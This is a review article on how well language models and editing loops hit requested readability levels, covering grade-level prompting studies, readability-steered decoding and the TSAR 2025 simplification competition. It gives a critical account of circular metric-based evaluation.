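| System | FK grades of the six passages | Mean | Standard deviation | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1, 6.3, 6.4, 6.6, 6.7, 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 4.2, 5.1, 6.2, 6.8, 7.9, 8.8 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 7.1, 7.3, 7.4, 7.6, 7.7, 7.9 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |

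A and B both hit the target grade on average, but only A is reliable. C never hits the target, yet it may be more useful than B. If C always writes one grade too high, the teacher can ask for grade 5 to get grade 6. Asking for a different grade doesn't help with B, because its next passage could be too easy or too hard.

Day and colleagues judged accuracy with a test that tends to favour systems like B. For each combination, they used a t-test to check whether the average score was further from the target grade than chance would explain. If it wasn't, they called the passages statistically equivalent to the target grade. But chance can explain a larger miss when scores vary widely, so an erratic system passes more easily than a steady one. Failing to find a difference also isn't evidence that there is none.

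At grade 6, the test passed GPT-4 Turbo with supplied keywords and failed the multi-agent system, which would have been the better choice for a teacher who wanted that grade. GPT-4 Turbo's passages had an average FK grade of 6.61 and the multi-agent system's averaged 6.73, but the multi-agent system's scores varied only about a third as much. The paper doesn't report how many passages scored between 6 and 7, but if the scores followed a bell curve, about 61 percent of the multi-agent system's passages did, against about 26 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's.

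The multi-agent system also did well at grade 8, averaging 8.49. The printed standard deviation of 0.045 would mean nearly all sixty passages were within a tenth of a grade of that average. It looks like a misprint for 0.45, which would still be a far smaller spread than any of the single prompts produced.

### Was grade 4 too hard?

No combination passed the test at grade 4, and Day and colleagues conclude that the models struggled there, which is true by the FK formula. In the text, they name Claude 3 with prompt chaining as the closest match, at 3.45, but according to the paper's table, Claude 3 with chain-of-thought prompting was closer, at 5.24.

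Whether the passages were unsuitable for fourth graders is less clear. A passage that hit the study's target of 4.5 exactly would fall just below Achieve the Core's range for grades 4–5, which runs from 4.51 to 7.73. Using the same bell-curve estimate, the choice of range changes which system looks best:

| System, asked for grade 4 | Share with an FK grade of 4 to 5 | Share in the school range for grades 4–5 |
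|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 5% | 74% |
| Claude 3, prompt chaining | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-4, multi-agent | 29% | 79% |

GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt looks hopeless by the first standard and fairly good by the second, while Claude 3 with prompt chaining looks respectable by the first and nearly useless by the second. Neither standard involves testing with children. A hit rate reported without the range used to calculate it leaves out the most important information.

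### What happened to the length and content

Day and colleagues asked for a constant length because models often simplify a text by summarizing it. In earlier trials, models had cut passages of more than 600 words to under 500. In the main study, GPT-4 Turbo changed the length by 11 to 17 percent on average, depending on the prompt, the multi-agent system by 9 percent, and Claude 3 by 13 to 45 percent. The paper nevertheless calls Claude 3 the best at keeping the original length, apparently because of a misread regression. The regression compared each model with the average of all three, and Claude 3 did not differ significantly from that average. But Mixtral had raised the average, in one case by changing the length by 216 percent.

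The results for keywords were worse. GPT-4 Turbo kept 56 percent of them with a plain prompt and 73 percent when the prompt listed the keywords and told it to keep them. Even the best system in the study, Claude 3, kept only 81 percent with the keywords listed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods that weren't given the keywords, since they had to guess which words the writers had marked.

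To check whether the rewrites preserved meaning, Day and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares two texts by how similarly a language model represents their words in context. Every combination averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 out of 1. For GPT-4 Turbo with supplied keywords, the score fell from 0.941 at grade 8 to 0.908 at grade 4, which they interpret as a loss of meaning. Some of the drop may be lost meaning, but even a good simplification has to change words, which tends to lower the score. Because they scored whole passages, the results also don't show whether a particular key phrase survived.

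The paper's sample passages are more informative. In one original, not even light "or other electromagnetic waves" can escape a black hole. The eighth-grade version changes this to light "or other electric rays", which is wrong because an electric ray is a fish. It also replaces "quasars" with "bright objects". The paper uses this passage as an example of a system that kept the length well.

The fourth-grade version of a passage about the racehorse Secretariat has eight sentences averaging under eight words. It keeps the fact that he set records but omits that he still holds the record for the fastest time. The sixth-grade version of a passage about orcas is better. The original describes how they charge an ice floe together and push it with their tails, but readers must infer what happens to the seal. The rewrite adds that the seal ends up in the water. A good teacher would add this too,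 but a strict check for added facts might count it against the model.

Day and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly assess the quality of the passages, and no pupils read them.

### Training a model on measured levels

Prompts describe a level in words or with a few examples. Another approach is to train the model on thousands of examples labelled with their level. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3, to explain medical text to patients.

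The researchers started with existing pairs of texts, such as a medical term and its definition in everyday language. They scored the second text of each pair with four readability formulas (Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog, ARI and Coleman-Liau) and averaged the results. They put that average into an instruction asking for an output "with a readability score around" it, and trained the model to produce the second text. This is instruction tuning, which means training on requests paired with suitable responses. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, and after enough of them the model learns how difficult a text with a score of 4 or 11 should be.

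On three sets of medical texts, the tuned model missed the requested grade by 2.00 on average and GPT-4 by 2.36. The improvement is modest, but the untuned LLaMA 3 had hardly responded to the requested grade at all. Since the same four formulas labelled the training texts and scored the output, the result shows only that the model learned the formulas' scale. (The paper prints the Reading Ease formula in place of the Flesch-Kincaid grade. This is presumably a slip, since averaging in a score that runs to 100 would have produced much larger errors.)

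On the medical texts, the general models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3) missed the requested grade by more as that grade rose. On the school passages, models had trouble with the lower grades instead. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Day and colleagues' models had to simplify dense paragraphs, while many of the medical inputs were a sentence or less, which is hard to turn into eleventh-grade prose without adding something. For one doctor's note, GPT-4 wrote "I will check back in three months" at every level. The tuned model's eleventh-grade version has 28 words and mentions assessing the patient's condition and adjusting the treatment. Tran and colleagues count this as a success for the tuned model, but GPT-4's sentence would suit almost any adult, and the longer version may add promises the doctor didn't make.

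Two medical experts, who also co-wrote the paper, compared the outputs without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the tuned model 71.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 23.3 percent. The preference was clearest at the lowest grades, where GPT-4's wording was often awkward. No patients took part, and some of the simplest versions changed or left out important medical details. "Increasing chest pain episodes" became "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which sounds like an injury. GPT-4 described one procedure as an X-ray of the spinal cord after doctors put a special dye around it. The tuned model called it "a special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside". Tran and colleagues praise this version for removing jargon, but it also leaves out the dye, which a patient would want to know about beforehand.

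### Newer models

The few prompt-only tests that cover recent models measure somewhat different things. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025. Each model answered each of 98 scientific queries in five versions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The test measured whether a model's answers became steadily more complex across the five versions, and did not require any version to match a particular grade level.

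The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of unfamiliar words at all four steps for 46 percent of the queries, compared with about 6 percent expected from guessing. Most of the difficulty came at the last step, from postdoctoral researcher to senior researcher, where the model increased the share for only 55 percent of the queries. Even people might disagree about how those two readers' needs differ. But Panigrahi and August report similar results for a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert. Length was much easier to control, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made its answers longer at every step for 99 percent of the queries.

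*Right at My Level* (2026) reports that models also did poorly at keeping to a beginner's English vocabulary. Their average coverage score was 42.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for the original texts.

The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 and already superseded. In *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) asked it about three kinds of spinal surgery, five times each in separate chats. The prompts mentioned that the user was unfamiliar with medical terms but did not request a grade. The average FK grade for each question ranged from 9.1 to 13.3, above the sixth- to eighth-grade level usually recommended for patients. These results don't show that GPT-5.4 would miss a requested grade. Explicitly asking for simpler text can lower the grade substantially. In *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education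 Materials*, ChatGPT's standard answers about breast surgery had a median FK grade of 10.0, and its simplified answers had a median of 5.8.

When Han and colleagues repeated the same prompt about spinal decompression surgery, the first answer had a Reading Ease score of 13.6, while the next three scored between 46.7 and 53.5. Some of that variation may come from layout. The answers had between 212 and 350 words, but one was counted as having only five sentences, an average of more than 40 words each. GPT-5.4 probably didn't write sentences that long. A bulleted list without full stops can count as one sentence, even though a patient may find it easier to read than a paragraph.

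## Editing until the readability score fits

When a model's draft misses the requested grade, a program can measure the gap and send the draft back for editing. In Day and colleagues' multi-agent system, one copy of GPT-4 edited another's drafts this way. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which the model only writes and edits, and ordinary code makes every decision. The system reaches the requested score almost every time, but Zhou and colleagues openly acknowledge that this proves little.

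### How the loop works

The user asks for a passage at one of five levels. The system then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a passage, or the user supplies one.
2. A program calculates the passage's readability score. If the score is inside the band for the requested level, the passage is finished.
3. If not, the program chooses a kind of edit (replacing words, changing sentence structure, or both) and the model carries it out.
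4. The program checks that the edited passage still contains the names, numbers and keywords of the original.
5. If the passage passes that check and its score is now in the band or closer to the middle of it, the program keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another kind. It gives up after five rounds.

The program stores every score and edit, so an editor can later find out why it accepted a passage.

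The score is the mean of four formulas: Flesch-Kincaid, ARI, Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog. Zhou and colleagues chose the mean because the four scores rarely all fall within the same narrow band. The easiest level, Level 1, covers grades 6 to 8, so their experiments don't test whether the loop could write for a fourth grader. The loop would try to make a good fourth-grade passage harder if the request were for Level 1.

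Splitting sentences lowers the average too. Suppose the earlier 100-word passage, with its 5 sentences and 150 syllables, has 450 letters and 10 words of three or more syllables. These are its scores before and after a writer splits every sentence in two:

| Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| ARI | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Coleman-Liau | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Gunning Fog | 12.0 | 8.0 |
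| Mean | 10.2 | 6.6 |

The passage falls from the band for Level 3 to the band for Level 1, and not one word has changed.

### A single prompt against the loop

In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote 38 passages of 300 or 600 words, on topics such as ancient trade routes. The program regenerated passages of the wrong length but did not correct for difficulty. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote 31.6 percent of their passages in the right band, and Grok wrote 21.1 percent, for a total of 32 out of 114.

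In the second experiment, models revised existing passages in 240 runs of the loop. GPT-5 mini hit the target readability score in 92.5 percent of its runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 95.0 percent and Grok in 98.8 percent, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

The table shows the average grade error, measured from the middle of each band. Each range spans the models. Where levels have the same range, it covers those levels together.

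| Level | Band | Error with a single prompt | Error after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–8 | −3.2 to −1.7 | +0.66 to +1.02 |
| 2 | 8–10 | −3.2 to −1.7 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
| 3 | 10–12 | +5.5 to +6.7 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
| 4 | 12–14 | +8.6 to +11.6 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
| 5 | 14–20 | +8.6 to +11.6 | +1.61 to +2.12 |

With a single prompt, the passages were too easy at the two lowest levels and much too hard at the others. The loop removed most of this error, though its passages were still somewhat hard for Levels 1 and 5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, at Level 5, the formulas may be very sensitive to dense prose or the edits may be too cautious. A simpler explanation may be that the loop stops as soon as a passage enters the band, so a passage that starts out too hard tends to finish just below the upper edge. The starting passages came from the system's own archive, and those written for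 Levels 4 and 5 probably scored above 20, the upper limit of the top band.

The rise from about 30 percent to over 90 percent may partly reflect differences between the two experiments other than the loop. The models wrote from a topic in the first experiment and revised a finished passage in the second, and only GPT-5 mini and Grok were tested in both. Zhou and colleagues don't report how far the passages were from their targets before revision.

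Still, repeated luck is unlikely to explain this. If GPT-5 mini had a 31.6 percent chance of a hit on each attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would hit only 68 percent of the time. Real repeats would probably do worse, because the misses at each level tended to be in the same direction. The measurements therefore very likely help. To find out how much, researchers would have to give the same models the same passages with and without the measurements. Zhou and colleagues list such a comparison as future work.

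### Did the model know the target?

Zhou and colleagues don't print their prompts, so it is unclear whether the misses in the first experiment were failures by the model. They write that a level is "not a label given to the model to interpret" but a numeric interval. That could mean that the prompt stated the interval, or only that the program used it for scoring. A passage that scores 4.5 is a failure if the prompt specified grades 6 to 8, but a sensible response if the prompt specified only "Level 1 of 5", because the model wasn't given the real target.

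The model seems to have responded to labels such as "simple" and "advanced" rather than to grade ranges. The passages averaged roughly grade 6 or 7 at Level 2 and about grade 17 at Level 3. A model aiming for grades 8 to 10 and then for grades 10 to 12 would be unlikely to jump ten grades between them. We would need to see the prompts to know whether they used such labels.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem calls for "a feedback mechanism, not a better prompt", but they did not try a better prompt. Some evidence suggests that one could help. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) had GPT-4o write Arabic essays with five kinds of prompt. The simplest prompt, which mentioned no reading level, gave weak control over difficulty. With a prompt that named a CEFR level and listed suitable vocabulary, the agreement between the requested levels and those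 predicted by a readability model was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But when Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi named the Flesch-Kincaid scale in their 2023 prompts, the scores did not improve, perhaps because a model can recognize the scale's name without being able to do the counting it requires.

### The content check

An editor who cares only about the score can lower it by deleting a long name or an awkward figure. To prevent this, the program works out what share of the original's entities (names of people, places and so on), numbers and keywords still appear after an edit. These shares are called recall, and the program combines them into one score:

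Fidelity = 0.45 × entity recall + 0.35 × number recall + 0.20 × keyword recall

An edit must score at least 0.72, and some small edits must score at least 0.85. Here is a made-up original:

> In 2015, Mayor Ana Ruiz opened the Harbour Line, a tram route from Milford to Eastbay. By 2020, the number of passengers had increased by 20 percent.

It has four entities (Ana Ruiz, Harbour Line, Milford and Eastbay) and three numbers. Suppose the program picks "opened", "tram", "route", "passengers" and "increased" as its keywords.

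| Edit | Entities kept | Numbers kept | Keywords kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "decreased" for "increased" | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 |
| Other words for all five keywords | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 |
| "the mayor" for "Mayor Ana Ruiz" and "a fifth" for "20 percent" | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.77 |

The first edit turns a success into a failure but passes easily because every name and number is still there. If "increased" weren't among the keywords, the edit would score a perfect 1. Zhou and colleagues use the same reversal, from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", as an example of an error their check can't detect. The third edit is a reasonable simplification, but it gets the lowest score of the three and would fail the stricter threshold. An edit could also add an invented sentence without lowering its score, since recall only counts what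 is missing.

The passages in the second experiment had an average fidelity of 0.92 to 0.93. A passage that lost one in six of its names and nothing else would score about the same. This is decent evidence that the loop did not reach its targets by mass deletion, although the program had already rejected edits that scored badly on this measure. To catch reversed facts, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a model that judges whether one statement follows from another.

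### Circular evaluation

The main problem with the loop's hit rates is that they are circular, since the same score guides the edits and decides what counts as a hit. Zhou and colleagues call them "close to tautological" as a statement about text difficulty. They add that the result was not guaranteed, since up to 7.5 percent of a model's passages never reached the band. So the hit rates do show that models can edit passages to move this score to a program's target.

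Machine translation offers better evidence of how misleading a circular test can be, because researchers there have compared the scores with human judgements. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each text and used an automatic metric to choose the best one. The chosen translations scored much better on that metric and somewhat better on similar metrics, but human raters found them no better than the translations the model produced without selection.

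A second metric is therefore an independent check only if it differs from the first. When Kovacs and colleagues chose translations using a suitable mix of different metrics, human raters did see an improvement. But Zhou and colleagues' four formulas are so similar that a passage with a misleading score on one will probably have misleading scores on the others.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of a large translation competition warn that some teams had tuned their systems to the same metrics that produced the preliminary ranking. They deal with this by having human judges decide the final ranking. Readability research has similar cases. In *Know-AI at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2025) guided an editing loop with a classifier that the organisers of their competition also used to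 score the entries.

In a small Japanese study, *Evaluating Readability of LLM-Simplified Texts Using Human Judgments and Automated Metrics*, Ichidate, Dai and Ogata did compare the target score with people's opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote eight English passages using a target Flesch score and written instructions. The average score rose from 46 to 63, and the average sentence length fell from 25 words to 13. Two native English speakers generally rated the new versions as more suitable for learners, but their ratings of sentence length had almost no correlation with the Flesch score (0.12). Their ratings of vocabulary correlated more strongly with the share of uncommon words (−0.67).

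Eight learners read original passages and eight others read rewritten ones, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. With so few learners, Ichidate and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference, and they did not test comprehension.

### Steering the model as it writes

Zhou and colleagues' loop corrects a passage after the model has written it. In *Toward Grade-Aligned Educational Text Generation with Training-Free Readability Steering*, Bialik and Cummings describe a way to correct the reading level during writing, which they call FK-steered decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. Bialik and Cummings' program calculates the FK grade of the text so far. If it is further from the target than a set tolerance,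 the program takes eight candidate tokens, looks three tokens ahead to see how each would change the grade, and adjusts their scores:

new score = old score + 4 × expected reduction in grade error

The program limits the expected reduction to between −1.5 and 1.5, so it can raise or lower a token's score by at most 6. Adding 6 makes a token about 400 times as likely relative to one whose score stays the same.

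Suppose the model has written "The pores of the leaf close at night" and the text so far is too hard. The next token could be a full stop or "because". A full stop lowers the grade by ending the sentence, so the program will tend to favour it, and the explanation may never appear. Armbruster and colleagues' biology author faced the same choice, but the program makes it at every step and without taking the biology into account.

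Bialik and Cummings tested the method with 20 requests for new passages and 10 for rewrites, at grades 3 to 12, using four freely available models and three randomness settings. The method reduced the average absolute error from 1.945 grades to 0.649. They chose the best of three tolerances for each combination of model and setting after seeing the results, but this lowered the second figure only slightly, since the error was 0.671 with a tolerance of zero throughout. In the best run, 26 of the 30 passages were within half a grade of the target and all 30 were within one grade, compared with 6 and 12 in the best run without steering.

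Steering had drawbacks. With a tolerance of zero, writing took about five times as long. In its best run, Mistral 7B produced passages that averaged 173 percent of the requested length. A model judge rated the rewrites between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source, with or without steering, but nobody compared its ratings with human ones.

This evaluation is circular too, because the Flesch-Kincaid formula both guided and scored the text. Bialik and Cummings acknowledge that their results don't show whether students understand the passages better. Both work for QuestionWell, an education company that published the paper on its website and has a commercial interest in the measure. The company compares its own product with competitors' by Flesch-Kincaid grade in a blog post, *Your AI tool promised grade level reading did you check*.

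Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, steered a model in much the same way but avoided the circularity. They replaced the formula with a second model that predicts how long a reader's eyes will stay on each word. Twenty-four people, half of them native English speakers, read the resulting stories while their eye movements were recorded. Steering moved both reading times and readers' difficulty ratings in the intended direction.

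The method worked better for making stories harder than for making them easier, and word length and familiarity accounted for most of the effect. Stories steered towards quick reading also tended to have longer sentences than those steered towards slow reading, whereas steering by FK grade would have favored shortening those sentences.

### Uses for a guaranteed score

Reliably hitting a score is useful when the score itself is required. If a law or hospital policy limits a leaflet to grade 8 on a named formula, the loop can meet that limit and record that it did. The same design suits word and character limits, because the count fully measures what is required.

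Researchers could also use it to hold a score constant. To test whether children find the geometry of the Moon's phases harder than the calendar, they could have a program edit both explanations to exactly the same FK grade. Any difference in the children's answers would then have to come from something the formula doesn't count.

The benefit to a teacher is less certain. If a draft for seventh graders scores at grade 17, the loop will probably improve it, because sentences that long are hard for almost anyone to read. But if a draft scores at 8.3 and the band ends at 8, the loop will edit a passage that may have nothing wrong with it, and the easiest edit may be to remove a "because". The teacher also has to read the result, because the content check would miss a reversed fact.

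Zhou and colleagues point out that their loop can use any acceptance test that gives a definite answer, including an outside judge's verdict. A better test would produce better passages, but using that same test to report success would also be circular. A publisher could avoid this by letting the loop edit a hundred passages, then giving a sample of the edited and unedited versions to two groups of seventh graders and asking both groups the same questions.

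## A competition to simplify English for language learners

Zhou and colleagues used their loop with one system and one score. In 2025, twenty teams worked on a similar problem, rewriting English paragraphs at B2 level or above for learners at A2 or B1, in a competition run by TSAR, an academic workshop on text simplification. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams submitted 48 sets of rewritten paragraphs, or runs. A program ranked the runs, and the top three all got a perfect score for reading level. By the same measure, the model answers written by teachers missed the target level about four times in ten.

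### The paragraphs and the classifier

The paragraphs came from the British Council's LearnEnglish website, which gives each reading passage a CEFR level. Teachers of English as a foreign language rewrote every paragraph twice, once for A2 and once for B1, and the teams did not see these reference versions of the test paragraphs. Each run contained 200 rewritten paragraphs. (The organisers' paper puts the number of test paragraphs at 80, but 200 outputs at two levels require 100, which is also the number in its table of teachers.)

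To estimate the level of each rewrite, the organisers trained three versions of ModernBERT, a small language model, on texts that already had CEFR labels. They trained one on 650 English documents, including Cambridge exam passages, another on about 13,500 English documents and sentences, and the third on about 57,000 texts in several languages. Each paragraph receives the label that one of the three versions predicted with the highest confidence.

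On 140 documents set aside for testing, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.89, and 99 percent of its labels were at most one level off. But these documents came from the same collections as some of the training texts, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works on rewritten paragraphs. The classifier also labelled none of the A1 documents correctly, though there were only three. The organisers had announced A1 as a third target on the competition's website, TSAR's *Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (2025), but later dropped it.

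A run's level score is its root mean square error (RMSE). The program numbers the CEFR levels from 1 to 6, squares the difference between each paragraph's label and its target, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is 0 if every paragraph has the right label and 1 if every paragraph is one level off.

The organisers also ran the classifier on the test set's reference versions, which two teachers had written. It gave the intended level to 65 percent of one teacher's texts and 61 percent of the other's, and was one level off on the rest, for RMSEs of 0.59 and 0.62. Alva-Manchego and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which seems generous. Half the texts were meant for A2 and half for B1, so labelling them all B1 would be right 50 percent of the time and never more than one level off, for an RMSE of 0.71.

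### How the ranking worked

For meaning preservation, the organisers used MeaningBERT, a language model trained on people's ratings of how well simplified sentences keep their meaning. It scores the similarity of two texts, here on a scale up to 1. They preferred it to BERTScore, the measure in Day and colleagues' study, because BERTScore often overrates texts that merely share words. They compared each rewrite with its source and with the teacher's reference, then rescaled all three measures to comparable ranges and combined them:

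overall score = 0.500 × level + 0.167 × similarity to source + 0.333 × similarity to reference

Finally, they rescaled the scores so that the best run got 1 and the worst got 48. The result, called AUTORANK, reflects how far apart the runs scored, not their positions in a ranking. The last run was so much worse than the others that the second-worst got 19.03.

| Run | Position | Level error (RMSE) | Similarity to source | Similarity to reference | AUTORANK |
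|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP, run 1 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.845 | 1.00 |
| UoL-UPF, run 3 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 1.41 |
| HIT-YOU, run 2 | 4 | 0.158 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 3.61 |
| Uniandes, run 1 | 9 | 0.212 | 0.817 | 0.814 | 5.56 |
| GRIPF, no word lists | 19 | 0.721 | 0.856 | 0.824 | 8.27 |
| HOPE, run 1 | 38 | 1.428 | 0.945 | 0.815 | 12.23 |
| GPLSI, run 3 | 48 | 0.883 | 0.221 | 0.182 | 48.00 |

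The organisers did not enter a baseline. The closest substitute is HOPE's first run, which used fixed rules to replace difficult words and left most of each paragraph unchanged. If the classifier rated every source paragraph B2, copying them all would give an RMSE of 1.58, so HOPE's rules achieved little. Yet the run's similarity to the references was 0.815, slightly above that of Uniandes, the fourth-placed team. This similarity measure carries a third of the weight, but it barely distinguishes a real rewrite from a near-copy.

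### From hundreds of candidates to one paragraph

The earlier *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego, 2024) looked for the best way to describe the reader in a prompt. It compared four prompts, which gave the name of the CEFR level, a description of what a reader at that level can understand, examples, or both the description and the examples. The study tested models from small versions of Flan-T5 up to GPT-4, all now long out of date. *Right at My Level* cites it as evidence that prompting alone does not reliably produce text at a given level.

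The winning team did not need a reliable prompt. Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues (2025), in *EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, describe a system that works in three steps:

1. Five models, one of them at two settings, rewrite the paragraph using four prompts. The first prompt repeatedly asks for a slightly simpler version. The second describes what learners at a CEFR level can read, for each level from B2 down to A1, and is adapted from Barayan and colleagues. The third asks for a US school grade, from 10 down to 1. The fourth lists edits to make, such as splitting sentences.
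2. The competition's own classifier labels every candidate. The program keeps those at the target level or, if there are none, those closest to it.
3. The program compares the remaining candidates with the original, using BERTScore and MeaningBERT, and submits the one with the highest average.

By this description, each model runs each prompt 20 times, making 480 candidates per paragraph, although the organisers put the number at up to 120. GPT-5 wrote 67 of the 200 paragraphs the system submitted, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, wrote 62. The first prompt produced just over half of the 200. Small steps may have helped because large jumps are difficult. Huynh and Cao (2025) found in *OUNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* that results depended heavily on the gap between the source and target levels.

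In the first step, the models write the same range of versions for an A2 learner as for a B1 learner. Only the classifier selects for the requested level, so the perfect level score doesn't show that any of these models can write for an A2 reader when asked.

### Choosing with the instrument that scores

All four top teams selected or revised their paragraphs with the official classifier. The organisers had released their evaluation scripts on 18 July, five weeks before the test paragraphs, and using them broke no rule.

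- Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues (2025), in *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, whose team came second, discarded every candidate with the wrong label whenever at least one had the right label. They could not see the references, so they chose the candidate that MeaningBERT rated most similar, on average, to the other good candidates.
- Shimada, Bian and colleagues (2025), in third place, filtered candidates by the official label before a model judge picked one.
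- Arias-Russi, Cohen-Solano and Manrique (2025), in *Uniandes at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, had one model write and another criticise. The critic saw the classifier's label and the MeaningBERT score, and the writer revised up to five or ten times.

This is circular evaluation again, and with enough candidates it almost guarantees a good score. If only one in twenty of a system's candidates gets the target label, a set of 80 independent candidates will contain at least one with that label 98 percent of the time. The program will find it whether or not the label is correct.

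EhiMeNLP's last step may even favour texts that the classifier has mislabelled. The original paragraphs are at B2 or above, so the A2-labelled candidate most similar to the original will tend to be one of the hardest. A B1 text mislabelled as A2 therefore has a good chance of being chosen.

Systems that didn't use the classifier matched its labels much less closely. GRIPF had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 criticise and revise each other's versions, and got an RMSE of 0.721, even though both models are stronger than any behind UoL-UPF's winning candidates. A system that always wrote at B1, whatever level was requested, would get 0.71. Hayakawa and colleagues' own sentence-by-sentence system, which used sentence length, Flesch scores and several other signals, had an unofficial RMSE of 0.693. When they pooled its candidates with others and filtered them all by the official label, the RMSE was zero.

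Access to the classifier did not guarantee a lower error, however. Wu and colleagues' editing loop used it and had an RMSE of 0.700, slightly worse than the 0.659 they got with Flesch-Kincaid grades instead. The loop revised one draft at a time, so it may have had too few versions to choose from.

Of the 48 runs, 18 had an RMSE below 0.6, so they matched the classifier about as well as the teachers did or better. Alva-Manchego and colleagues infer that current systems are beginning to saturate the automatic measures. Selecting paragraphs with those measures would improve the scores even if the paragraphs were no better.

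The filter probably still helped. A classifier that is nearly always within one level on exam texts should catch a paragraph that is still at C1, and the similarity check penalises versions that become simple by leaving things out. Simplifying a text and preserving its meaning do conflict, as Przybyła (2025) found in *STARLING at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* when adjusting difficulty sentence by sentence. The leading teams may well have submitted good paragraphs, but the ranking can't confirm this because it scored them with the same classifier and similarity check used to select them.

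### One paragraph and a linguist

The organisers had neither the time nor the money for people to judge the runs, so nobody knows whether teachers or learners would rank them in the same order. The closest thing to a check is Hayakawa and colleagues' case study of a single paragraph about a crime writer named Terrie Sharp. The classifier put 51 of the team's candidate simplifications at A2, and a linguist commented on 30 of them, including the one the team submitted.

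| Candidate | Similarity to reference | Linguist's view |
|---|---|---|
| The version submitted | 0.847 | A strong fit for A2 |
| Says she won an award "for writing about crimes" | 0.874 | Easy to read but inaccurate |
| Says she "uses her stories to appear" on television | 0.842 | Reverses cause and effect |
| Says she grew up in "a poor area of Glasgow" | 0.768 | The best for A2 learners |
| Mentions "quiet TV programs" | 0.723 | Wrong meaning, difficult words |

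The system made a good choice here. MeaningBERT's score for the version in the last row matches the linguist's judgement, but the two often differ on the other versions. The linguist's favourite has one of the lowest scores of the 30, and a version that the linguist considered inaccurate has the highest. Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that MeaningBERT often scores versions higher for shared wording and lower for helpful changes, such as splitting a sentence.

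The linguist's notes are also an imperfect standard. The linguist discusses the automatic scores in them, so the judgements were not blind. In one note, the linguist criticises a version for using the word "knowledge", which doesn't appear in it. The complaint about the award is also harsh, since Sharp's prize was the Olive Crime Writer Award.

The teacher also made a mistake in the reference, describing Glasgow as "a place with a lot of crime" when the original says this of one estate in the city. A candidate that kept the distinction would get no credit for it on the measure that carries a third of the total weight.

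### Can a text have a CEFR level?

CEFR levels were designed to describe people. *CEFR-Based Sentence Difficulty Annotation and Assessment* (Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara, 2022) extends them to sentences by defining a sentence's level as that of a person who can readily understand it. Experienced English teachers labelled 17,000 sentences by this rule, and the TSAR organisers used the collection to train their classifier. Because the labels are teachers' predictions about learners, the classifier can at best predict how such a teacher would label a sentence.

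How far to trust the classifier depends on how often teachers would assign the same level. The TSAR organisers could not measure this because each teacher had rewritten different paragraphs. Their figures of 61 and 65 percent combine two kinds of error, since a teacher may have missed the intended level or the classifier may have mislabelled the paragraph. Separating the two would require several teachers to label the same paragraphs without knowing the intended level.

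Even if teachers agreed perfectly, how easy a text is would still depend partly on the reader. According to the CEFR descriptor that Barayan and colleagues used, A2 readers can understand short texts with very common words and some shared international vocabulary. Which words are shared depends on the learner's first language. In an example from *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scientists take 500 *snimkov* (pictures) in the B1 version and 500 *foto* in the A2 version. An English speaker will recognise *foto* without having learned it, but a learner whose language has an unrelated word for a photograph will not.

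The results from the teachers' texts give little reason to think that the classifier can distinguish between two neighbouring levels, which TSAR required. It can probably make the much coarser distinction between a text for beginners and one for advanced learners.

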